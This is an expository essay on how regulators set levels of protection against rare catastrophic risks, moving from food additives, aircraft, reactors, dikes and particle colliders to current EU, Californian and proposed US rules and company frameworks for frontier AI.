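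Equal protection is a further reason to fix a level. Under van Dantzig's formula for Dutch dikes, the best flood probability rises as the property at risk falls. If dikes cost the same everywhere, an area with a tenth of South Holland's property would get a flood probability of 1 in 12,500 a year instead of 1 in 125,000. Its residents would be ten times as likely to be flooded because they owned less or had fewer neighbours. A national level would give everyone the same protection against floods, but at a higher cost per household in thinly populated places. People's risks from air pollution or bad food could still differ widely.

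A stated level can also help courts hold officials to account. The EU treaties require a "high level of protection" in environmental policy, and Misonne (2015), in *The Importance of Setting a Target*, argues that this requirement supports the legitimacy of bold measures and prevents governments from plainly disregarding environmental protection. It helped to overturn a Commission decision on hazardous substances in electronic equipment in 2008, and it helped the Commission defend its decisions in two pesticide cases of 2008 and 2009.

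In a 2018 lecture, Misonne asked "Proportionality to what?" while discussing a 2017 Court of Justice ruling on national rules stricter than the EU's. She answered that a measure should be proportionate to the goal it pursues. But the goal itself can be too weak. In the same lecture, she quoted a finding that several EU air quality standards were laxer than the health evidence suggested they should be. A measure that met those standards would be proportionate to the chosen level of protection and still leave people breathing harmful air.

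### What a life costs in different fields

Equal protection against one hazard can lead to very uneven spending across hazards. In the invented example, the extra $1.7 billion a year for the ban prevents about one death a decade. The same money could prevent 170 deaths a year elsewhere, at $10 million each. Majone calls this the opportunity cost of precaution and argues that the Commission ignored it in its guidance. Controlling poorly understood, low-level risks uses resources that could often do more against large, familiar ones. Because authorities often adopt such measures one at a time and under political pressure, he expects them to distort priorities.

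Defenders of the level test can reply that if companies bear the $1.7 billion cost of a ban, cancelling the ban does not free public money for hospitals or safer roads. This weakens the comparison with 170 lives, but customers, workers and shareholders still pay the cost, and they might have spent some of that money on their own safety.

Another reply is that people may reasonably be stricter about risks they did not choose and about disasters that kill many at once. This can justify a higher cost per death prevented, but hardly one 1,700 times the value used elsewhere, as in the step to the ban. If an authority publishes the implied cost alongside its chosen level of protection, people can at least see the difference and ask for the reason.

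### How much freedom the level gives officials

Majone's other objection is that officials can move the level to suit their decisions. "An adjustable peg can justify any measure", he wrote, and such a peg makes cost-benefit and risk analysis superfluous. He was criticizing the Commission's claim that the comparison of costs and benefits should take into account what the public finds acceptable. If the authority decides what the public will accept, and may decide differently next year, the comparison cannot constrain the authority.

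He supported the charge with the early history of Europe's ban on growth hormones in cattle. In the 1980s the Commission's own scientific experts reported that hormones used according to good veterinary practice would do no significant harm. The Commission began to reconsider the ban, but the European Parliament opposed any change and the Commission cancelled further meetings of the experts. The ban stayed in force, but its stated purpose then shifted from health to the interests of consumers in general, a purpose that needed no scientific support.

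A government can guard against this by stating its level early and precisely and applying it evenly, as in the reply to the circularity objection. But von Schomberg observes that levels are hardly ever numerical, so governments seldom take these steps. Majone's objection is therefore stronger against the test as governments use it than against the test itself.

The risk-size test also gives officials discretion. They choose the value of a death avoided, the discount rate for future harm and the range of probabilities. An agency can change the result by leaving out a benefit, as the US Environmental Protection Agency did with avoided deaths from air pollution. Critics can redo a published calculation with other figures, though. They can do the same with a numerical level of protection, but not with a promise of "high" protection.

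### Weighing at the last step

A court or tribunal could limit both the cost and the officials' freedom by weighing the measure's benefits against its burdens. In *Ecological proportionality*, the environmental lawyer Winter traces the old EU formula for proportionality largely to nineteenth-century German police law. He divides the formula into four steps, with this weighing last, after tests of the aim, the measure's effectiveness and the alternatives.

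Some international lawyers want arbitrators to drop the final step in disputes under investment treaties, which let foreign companies claim compensation from governments for unfair treatment or for measures that amount to expropriation. They argue that the step undoes a government's right to choose its level of protection. A measure reaches the final step only if no milder one would achieve the same protection, so if a tribunal then finds the burden excessive, the government can only choose weaker protection. Suppose the chosen level is 1 in 100,000 and a tribunal rejects the compulsory redesign as too expensive. The ban costs even more, so the government has to settle for inspection at 1 in 10,000, a level that the tribunal has in effect chosen. Under the lawyers' proposal, a non-discriminatory measure that pursues a permissible aim by the least restrictive means would not breach the treaty.

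The obvious reply is that nothing would then limit the cost. Winter, who proposes protecting nature by the same four steps, gives the example of a highway that can only run through a nature reserve and would add just 5% to traffic capacity. No other route would do less damage, so the highway passes the first three steps and only the fourth can stop it. Likewise, only the fourth step can stop a safety measure that puts a whole industry out of business to remove a tiny remaining risk.

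The lawyers are right that weighing at the last step can override the chosen level of protection. Whether that is a reason to abolish the step depends on who should do the weighing. Elected governments, unlike arbitrators, answer to the people they protect. But foreign companies have no vote, and a government may find it easy to choose an expensive level when foreigners pay for it. Investment tribunals also usually award money instead of striking down the measure, so a government can keep its level if it pays. The prospect of a large award may still deter it from choosing that level.

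Without the final step, a tribunal could still consider costs when it compares alternatives. Winter notes that alternatives rarely achieve an aim to exactly the same degree, and he accepts that high costs may justify an option that is only second best for the environment. He also shows that the definition of the aim determines which alternatives count. If the aim is transport between two cities, a railway is an alternative to a road. If the aim is a six-lane highway in a set corridor, the only alternatives are small shifts in its course. A government can similarly exclude alternatives by defining its level of protection in terms of the product it wants to ban.

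### Letting the risk set the level

Many of these arguments are compatible with a mixed position, in which the size of the risk helps determine the level of protection, and that level then determines the measure. A legislature would consider how likely and severe the harm might be, whether it could be reversed, who would bear it and roughly what protection would cost. It would then set a level of protection for a whole class of hazards. Officials would look for the least burdensome measure that achieved that level, without weighing costs again for each product.

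The Pfizer judges' list of factors for choosing a level of protection fits the first stage, except that it omits cost. Australia's quarantine grid already set a lower acceptable likelihood for graver harm. Von Schomberg also combines the two tests. In his definition of the precautionary principle, measures are based on a broad cost-benefit analysis that gives priority to health and the environment, and they must be proportionate to the chosen level of protection. He concluded from EU case law that this analysis can favour a measure other than the least restrictive one. He also accepted that new knowledge may require a government to redefine the level.

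The mixed position addresses some of each side's arguments. Elected politicians decide how much risk some people may impose on others, and they do so before they know which company will lose money. Companies can predict what the rules will require. If the politicians see the implied prices when they set the levels, they can also correct the worst differences in those prices between fields.

Setting the level of protection first does not settle the dispute, because people who disagreed about a ban will now disagree about the level, with the same arguments about the value of a life and the reliability of the estimates. When nobody has a usable probability, the size of the risk cannot help much in choosing the level, and the legislature must rely mainly on how severe and reversible the harm would be.

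The harder problem comes when new information makes the level much more expensive to meet than the body that set it expected. In the example, engineers find that the redesign leaves twice the permitted risk, so only the ban would meet the level. If officials may relax the level whenever this happens, the mixed position becomes the risk-size test applied later, but if nobody may relax it, cost has no limit after the first decision. A workable rule would let only the body that set the level change it, at fixed reviews or on stated grounds, and require it to publish its reasons. The ban might still go ahead, but the legislature would have to decide that it was worth the money.

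## Near-zero risk limits in other fields, and what can be proved

A legislature that sets a very strict level of protection has to ask whether anyone can show that a measure meets it. Inspectors can check a limit of 1 in 100 by counting failures, but at 1 in a million or a billion, failures are too rare to count in a reasonable time, so officials must rely on calculations and the assumptions behind them. Several authorities have set limits that low anyway, with mixed results.

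### One in a billion flight hours

American rules for large passenger aircraft require any "catastrophic" system failure, one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, to be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, defines this as a probability of about 1 in a billion or less per flight hour. Less severe failures may be more likely, up to about 1 in 10 million per flight hour for one that could kill or seriously injure a few passengers.

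The number goes back to British regulators in the 1960s, who needed a standard for Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that faulty systems caused a tenth of them, so they wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one in 10 million hours. Because adding up every hazard proved impractical, they assumed there were at most 100 ways for the systems to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of that limit.

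A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can test a system for that long. Engineers instead measure how often the parts fail and calculate how often several would fail together. Suppose an aircraft has three independent flight computers, each of which fails once in 1,000 hours. The chance that all three fail in the same hour is 1 in a billion, and a few months of testing can confirm each computer's failure rate. But if one failure in a hundred comes from a shared fault that stops all three, the chance rises to 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the limit.

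The FAA therefore doesn't rely on the number alone. Under its rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure, with narrow exceptions such as physically implausible failures. Manufacturers must also look for common causes, including fire, lightning and maintenance errors. A calculated probability of 1 in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA has kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

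### Reactors, dikes and Martian dust

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set safety goals by comparison with risks that people already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents. The plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to the local risk of dying of cancer. If about 1 American in 2,000 dies in an accident each year, the first goal limits the added risk to about 1 in 2 million a year.

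The goals were set out in a policy statement, not a regulation. According to the NRC, they mainly influenced how officials judge whether to order safety improvements at existing plants. Evidence that a plant meets the goals comes largely from risk studies, which calculate how combinations of failures could lead to an accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, found these studies unreliable. Two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, had the same design and owner, yet an accident at Watts Bar was first calculated to be 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah. Recalculation cut the difference to a factor of two. The group also reported that a backup shutdown system in plants designed by General Electric had worked much less reliably than the studies' estimates.

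Under the Dutch limit, by 2050 at the latest, nobody living behind the dikes should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying in a flood, according to the government's Delta Programme. Engineers cannot measure that chance by inspecting a dike, so the government has converted the limit into flood probabilities for each stretch of dike. If a flood in some area would kill 1 in 100 residents, for example, a flood probability of 1 in 1,000 a year would meet the limit.

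The standard is stricter where a flood could kill many people or cause great economic damage. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Safety Standards* uses a dangerous car fault to explain why. If the fault kills one person a year for every 100,000 cars, 1,000 cars cause one death in a century, which hardly anybody notices. Ten million cars cause 100 deaths a year, although each driver's risk is the same. A limit on individual risk alone can therefore allow a very large total risk.

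Planners of missions to bring rock and soil back from Mars have worked to a limit of about 1 in a million on the chance that unsterilised Martian material escapes on Earth. A study group of the European Science Foundation (2012) compared this level of assurance with the numerical limits that regulators use in other fields and considered how engineers could verify it. The limit covers only escape, and the group separately examined how a release might affect people or the environment.

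Engineers cannot repeat a Mars sample return mission thousands of times to see how often a container leaks. NASA (2022) planned to rely on "breaking the chain" of contact with Mars through several layers of protection, starting with an enclosure that keeps Martian dust off the sample container. NASA's *Planetary Protection Mars Sample Return and Curation Activities Publication Update* (2026) lists recent studies of the mission's reliability and of how to use computer models to plan tests.

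### A literal zero: the Delaney clause

In 1958 the US Congress set a zero limit for food additives that cause cancer. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed small residues of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. James Delaney, a congressman from New York, wanted the door to such residues "slammed shut and locked", and scientists told Congress that they could not determine a safe dose of a carcinogen. Congress added Delaney's clause to the food law. Under it, an additive that causes cancer in people or animals cannot count as safe, however small the dose or large the benefit.

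The clause was easy to enforce in one respect, because Congress had used a yes-or-no test in place of a probability that nobody could measure. A laboratory can find out whether a substance gives rats tumours, but it cannot show that a trace of the substance causes fewer than one cancer in a million people.

Better science made that test harder to meet. Michigan State University (2021) notes that in 1958 scientists knew of few carcinogens and had much cruder instruments for detecting them. As the instruments improved, scientists found residues in food that had previously seemed clean.

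Congress had an early warning of this problem in 1962, when it allowed farmers to give animals cancer-causing drugs if approved tests found no residue in the meat. Congresswoman Leonor Sullivan objected that new tests kept finding what old ones had missed, and recalled that removing hormone-treated chickens from the market had cost the government $10 million. She tried to delete the exception but failed.

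The FDA later defined "no residue" as any amount too small to pose a significant risk. *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, rejected part of that approach, concluding that the FDA could not call meat residue-free if an approved method revealed a residue, however small the risk. But the FDA did not have to adopt a more sensitive method when one became available. For these drugs, "no residue" therefore meant no residue that the approved method could detect.

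Pesticides raised a different problem because the law treated raw and processed food differently. On raw food, regulators could weigh a pesticide's risks against its benefits. If processing concentrated the residue above the level allowed on the raw crop, the law classed it as a food additive and the Delaney clause applied. A 1987 study by the National Academy of Sciences found that strict enforcement might bar some pesticides while allowing more dangerous ones whose residues did not concentrate.

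In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to relax the rule by leaving four cancer-causing pesticides in use on the ground that their risk was "de minimis", or too small to matter. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that decision in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). It held that Congress had meant to ban all cancer-causing additives "regardless of the degree of risk involved", and that only Congress could change the law, even if the EPA's approach was more enlightened.

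In 1996 Congress adopted a single standard for pesticides in raw and processed food, which EPA's *Highlights of the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* describes as "a reasonable certainty of no harm". Bauer (1997), in *The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996*, welcomed the end of an impractical rule but warned that regulators would now have to measure uncertain risks and benefits.

The clause still covers other additives. In January 2025 the FDA (2025) withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 because large doses had caused cancer in male rats, through a hormonal mechanism specific to rats. The FDA wrote that the evidence did not support claims of a risk to people. A ban on the dye therefore fails any version of the risk-size test, but a chosen protection level of zero requires it because no milder measure would meet that level.

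### A ceiling with weighing below it

British safety regulators avoid this outcome with their gross-disproportion rule, under which costs count only once the risk is below a fixed upper limit.

The physicist Adrian Kent cites British risk limits for solid nuclear waste in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. The National Radiological Protection Board required a waste site to keep the yearly risk of serious harm below 1 in 100,000 for the people most exposed. The operator then had to continue looking for improvements until the risk was below 1 in a million.

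Suppose a site exposes each of 100 people to a 5 in a million risk of death a year, and a better barrier would cut this to 1 in a million. The barrier would avoid 0.0004 deaths a year, worth $4,000 at $10 million per death. Under the rules of thumb British nuclear inspectors use for gross disproportion, the operator should pay up to somewhere between $8,000 and $40,000 a year for it, depending on how high the inspectors considered the risk. If the risk had started at 5 in 100,000, the operator would have had to bring it below the ceiling first, with no such limit on cost.

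Under a near-zero risk limit, a more sensitive instrument would not cause the trouble it caused under the Delaney clause, because finding a smaller trace does not matter if the risk is already low enough. But somebody has to estimate the risk, and at 1 in a million the estimate may be less reliable than it looks.

### What a safety argument can prove

Suppose a careful report concludes that an experiment has a 1 in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should simply adopt that figure, because it is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may be flawed.

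Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen with a sound argument or with a flawed one, and these cases cannot both be true, so their probabilities add up to the total. The probability of each case is the chance that the argument is sound (or flawed) multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given that it is. Therefore

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* | *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* | not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

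The report supplies only *P*(*X* | *A*), here 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the second part of the sum is 1 in a million. The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Cutting the report's estimate to 1 in a trillion would hardly change the total.

The flaw rate may be higher than 1 in 1,000. One study of a medical database found that journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers. It estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

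Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways an argument can fail. The calculation may be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units. The model may leave something out. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had neglected the decay of one form of lithium. The underlying theory may also be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was at most 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it.

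If a report estimates a risk at 1 in a billion, extra uncertainty could raise that figure far more than lower it, because the true risk can be at most 1 in a billion lower but could be far higher. For a risk of 50%, extra uncertainty could lower the figure as easily as raise it. The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, since it might turn 10% into 10.001%.

Another objection is that the reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove that doing so will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of causing such a disaster, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel out. The formula therefore matters only where somebody can describe how the harm might happen.

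Even then the inputs are rough, but authorities often have to use rough figures. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials either.

### The particle collider reports

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in 2000, some people feared it might produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions in space for billions of years. If these produced dangerous strangelets, stars would explode more often than astronomers observe. From this, one group calculated that the risk was less than 2 in a billion per year of operation.

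The calculation had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues note that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance that the argument fails somewhere. For the possibility of an error to add no more than 2 in a billion to the estimated risk, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 1 in 1.5 million, and nobody had argued for such a figure.

In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety argument for RHIC. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected calculation put the risk even lower, below 1 in a trillion a year, but RHIC had already run for five years based on the flawed argument.

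For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in Geneva, the worry was black holes. The main safety paper, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, used three arguments in sequence:

- Several theories predict that any black holes would evaporate at once.
- If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced stable black holes that the Earth or stars would have trapped.
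- If they lost their charge as well, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would already have destroyed old stars that astronomers can still see.

The later arguments matter only if the earlier ones fail, so a single mistake would not leave the Earth unprotected.

Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned a figure below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk. With a number that small, the first part of the formula is negligible, and the risk is effectively the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster if there is a flaw.

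Ord and colleagues applied this to the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a risk of about 1 in 6.5 million of a disaster that kills everyone. Even if the chance of a flaw in the safety argument were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They thought nobody could justify that figure without a further argument, and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the existing report. They expected the LHC to go ahead anyway, and it did.

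### How low the limit should be for the whole planet

The physicists calculated a bound on the risk before anyone had said what bound would be acceptable. In its first report on RHIC, one group said that bounds of up to about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the group removed the comment and declined to say what risk was acceptable. This is an example of the circularity objection, because whatever bound the physicists calculated became the level of protection.

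One group had put the risk from ten years of RHIC below 2 in 100 million. Kent multiplied this bound by the six billion people then alive to get up to 120 expected deaths. He thought that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, so the bound alone could not justify running it.

He then derived a limit from the waste rules, under which a yearly risk above 1 in a million needs further reduction even if the accident would kill only about five people. An event that would kill everyone is about a billion times worse, so its limit is about a billion times lower, around 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. If the roughly 10¹⁷ future lives lost over the next billion years also count, the limit falls to about 1 in 10²² a year.

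One reply is the "asteroid test", under which any artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about 1 in a billion a year. The American nuclear goals also set the limit for a new risk relative to existing ones, but at only a thousandth of the existing risk. Kent rejected the test because an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. For example, the fact that everyone eventually dies would not excuse an industry for killing 10,000 people a year.

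Kent's limits follow from his premises, but no single safety argument could show that an experiment meets them. If an argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 1 in 10¹¹ to meet even the looser limit. Three independent arguments like this would all be flawed only once in a trillion times. The chance of disaster if all three were flawed would then only have to be below 1 in 1,000, which is easier to defend. But Kent warned that the theoretical arguments about RHIC and the evidence from cosmic rays were not independent, since the cosmic-ray evidence also relied on theory. The same problem arises with the three flight computers.

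### Test data, repetition and redundancy

Near-zero limits have worked best where engineers could test the parts, operate the whole system many times and add backups. The examples differ widely in how far engineers could do these things.

| Example | Test data | Repetition | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner systems | Extensive, for parts and whole aircraft | Millions of flights | Required by rule |
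| Nuclear reactors | Good for parts, poor for severe accidents | Many years of operation, few severe accidents | Backup power and shutdown systems |
| Dutch dikes | Long water records, few extreme floods | Every storm season, but rarely near the limit | Limited, though evacuation can save lives |
| Mars sample return | Ground tests of equipment, none on Martian life | None | Several layers of containment |
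| Delaney clause | Animal tests for each substance | Many substances | Not needed for a ban |
| Particle colliders | Cosmic rays as a natural experiment | Vast in nature, but under different conditions | Several arguments, partly dependent |

Repeated use exposes errors in safety calculations. If a manufacturer's calculation for an aircraft system is badly wrong, engineers will soon find out from the fleet's flights. Redundancy also helps, because one computer can fail in flight while the others keep the aircraft safe, so engineers learn the true failure rate without a crash. The Dutch had less opportunity to learn this way about their river dikes, and for decades believed they were much safer than they were.

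No one can learn the probability of a disaster that would end everything by observing how often it happens. Ord and colleagues recommend checking whether the model used to estimate that probability correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents, having other people repeat the calculations independently, and having a "red" team argue that the danger is real. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent also wanted one group to look for flaws in another group's case, since even a 1 in a million chance of error is alarming when the whole planet is at stake.

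None of this would be likely to establish a risk below 1 in 10¹⁵. For a collider, only leaving it switched off would certainly meet such a limit. Kent thought that Brookhaven, the laboratory that runs RHIC, had an option between a ban and going ahead. It could have done more theoretical work, and perhaps a cautious series of preliminary experiments, before the full one, which he thought would almost certainly have lowered the bounds on the risk a great deal.

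## Levels of protection now set for catastrophic AI outcomes

Kent could work out a risk limit for particle colliders because British regulators had already written one for nuclear waste. Applying the level test to AI requires a similar limit, set by somebody with the authority to do so. Current laws, bills and company policies instead use words such as "acceptable", "catastrophic" and "imminent". Several describe the harm quite exactly but are much vaguer about how probable it is allowed to be.

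"Catastrophic" also covers very different harms. The threshold in Californian law is about 50 deaths, while most arguments about AI catastrophe concern mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. A probability that people would tolerate for an event that kills 50 people could be far too high for human extinction.

### Acceptable risk in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 with stricter duties for riskier uses of AI. Article 9 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that police use or that affect access to jobs and education. Developers must manage the risks until they can judge the residual risk acceptable. In the original proposal, they also had to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design.

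*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) traces that phrase to EU rules on medical devices. The device rules add that makers need not reduce a risk further if doing so would worsen the balance of benefits and risks, but the Commission left this qualification out of its AI proposal. In 2010 it had objected to an international standard that let device makers take costs into account. The bodies that certify devices then complained that they no longer knew when a maker could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised clients to keep considering costs but put the calculations in a separate document.

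A developer can always add one more safeguard, so "as far as possible" doesn't define how much protection is enough, as a level of protection would. In practice, certifiers accepted "state of the art" measures as proof that a maker had done enough. Fraser and Bello y Villarino found "state of the art" vague to the point of circularity, and thought that for medical devices it meant something like current good industry practice.

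The European Parliament wanted developers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" and to weigh safeguards against a system's benefits. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred this approach because it would make the cost comparisons explicit, but they also wanted regulators and the people affected to help decide which risks are acceptable. The Act that became law in 2024 kept the word "acceptable" and adopted the wording on technical feasibility.

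If technical feasibility were the only standard in Article 9 of the EU AI Act, a hazard that engineers barely know how to control could pass with a large remaining risk, while one they control well would have to meet a much stricter standard. The requirement that the remaining risk be "acceptable" is supposed to prevent this, but the article gives no figure for how much risk may remain. The Commission's proposal also let developers certify most systems themselves, so the company selling the product would usually be the first to judge what risk European society should accept.

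### The Code of Practice

The Act sets separate duties for the most advanced general-purpose models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk". Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice published in 2025. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, a policy for how the company will identify, assess and reduce the most serious risks from its models.

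The Code leaves each developer to define its own criteria for accepting a risk. Developers must estimate and model risks with "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Code does not define these methods and that experts disagree about what they are. Device makers, too, could not tell from this phrase where to stop reducing risk.

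The Code does constrain developers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that they must explain why they went ahead with a release. If the risk is still unacceptable after they have added safeguards, they are expected to add more, stop the release or withdraw the model. This works like the level test, except that the regulated company chooses the level of protection, whereas in the beef hormones dispute Europe chose it for its own consumers.

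### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

In the United States, the states legislated first. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, treats an AI risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

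The figure of 50 deaths determines which harms a company's framework has to address, but not how likely those harms are allowed to be. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing an attack that kills 51 people, and another has a 1 in 10 million chance. The first would cause about five deaths a year on average, and the second about one every 200,000 years. Both attacks would count as catastrophic, so the figure gives no reason to treat the two models differently.

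The figure also doesn't distinguish an attack that kills 51 people from one that kills 50 million. Australia's quarantine grid allowed graver harms only at much lower likelihoods. A similar grid for AI would need severity levels well above 50 deaths.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, and California can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of those frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Stricter promises are easier to break, so the fines give companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

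### When Washington could block a model

In early December 2026, Congress was considering three main bills on the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The bills differ in who would decide how much danger is too much.

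| Bill | Who would evaluate models | How the government would limit risk |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding safety standards, with power to block a release that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before any release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

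Hashim and colleagues regard the SAFE AI Act, sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican, as the strongest of the three. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs, one of the sponsors, on an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". That power would begin almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months.

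*Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI commentary for company risk officers, criticises emergency powers because nobody has said what evidence would trigger them. "Serious" and "immediate" describe severity and timing, but two officials could still read the same evaluation and disagree about whether to act, and a court would have little to check either decision against.

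Congress could leave the number to the government's safety standards instead of writing it into law, much as the FAA set 1 in a billion for aircraft. Specialists can revise a standard faster than Congress can amend a law, and the Delaney clause showed how badly outdated a limit fixed in statute can become. But if the standards only list tests that a model must pass, officials will have chosen a level of protection without stating it, and anyone who wants to dispute that level will have to infer it from the tests.

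The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources used to develop models. Bounds on resources limit something that may lead to harm without stating a probability of harm, so they are not a level of protection. They are easier to enforce because inspectors can count computer chips, whereas they cannot directly measure the probability of a catastrophe.

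FRONTIER grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong post, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned the core of the draft into a bill on 23 July 2026, seven weeks after the draft appeared. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the terms the draft defined. Acceptable mitigation differs from acceptable risk, because a company could take every precaution that others in the industry consider adequate and still leave a probability of disaster that the public would reject.

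Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has circulated its own draft bill in Congress with a much more exact trigger. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft, which Politico obtained. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Politico noted that the wording mirrors California's.

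The word "imminent" matters more here than the death toll. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone start a pandemic that kills five million people would account for 5,000 expected deaths a year, a hundred times the draft's figure. Yet a lawyer could reasonably argue that the pandemic is not imminent, because there is a 99.9% chance it won't happen this year. The draft would limit measures to immediate risks, which the European Commission told authorities not to do in its guidance of 2000.

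In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is today. Anthropic defended the draft as a set of sensible policies it had been proposing to lawmakers since June. A narrow trigger protects companies from arbitrary bans, which is a reason to state any level of protection precisely. But defining the size of the harm precisely doesn't help much if the required probability is set by an adjective that only near-certain disasters might satisfy.

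### Capability thresholds in place of risk levels

The companies' own frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set one for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would cross it by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

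Developers have a good reason to use capability thresholds: they can test what a model can do before they release it, but nobody can test how often people will misuse it. A capability threshold is a proxy standard like those von Schomberg found in the regulation of modified crops, and it has the same weakness, which is that it can diverge from what it represents.

Ziosi and colleagues point out that the harm also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to carry out an attack and what else they can obtain. Suppose a model can guide a skilled chemist through making a nerve agent. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, more people can use that guidance, so the risk rises even though the model's score stays the same on every test. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve companies they assessed did little or nothing to track such changes.

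The companies also respond differently when a model reaches a threshold. Some will not release the model or will stop developing it. Others apply stricter safeguards at each successive threshold. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies often leave no safety margin for errors in the tests. A company usually uses its newest systems internally first, and outsiders know little about how the company makes decisions there.

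### Twelve frameworks, scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, tried to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to. They studied the twelve companies that had published frameworks after developers promised to do so at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

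Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so part of each company's shortfall comes from not doing what another company already does.

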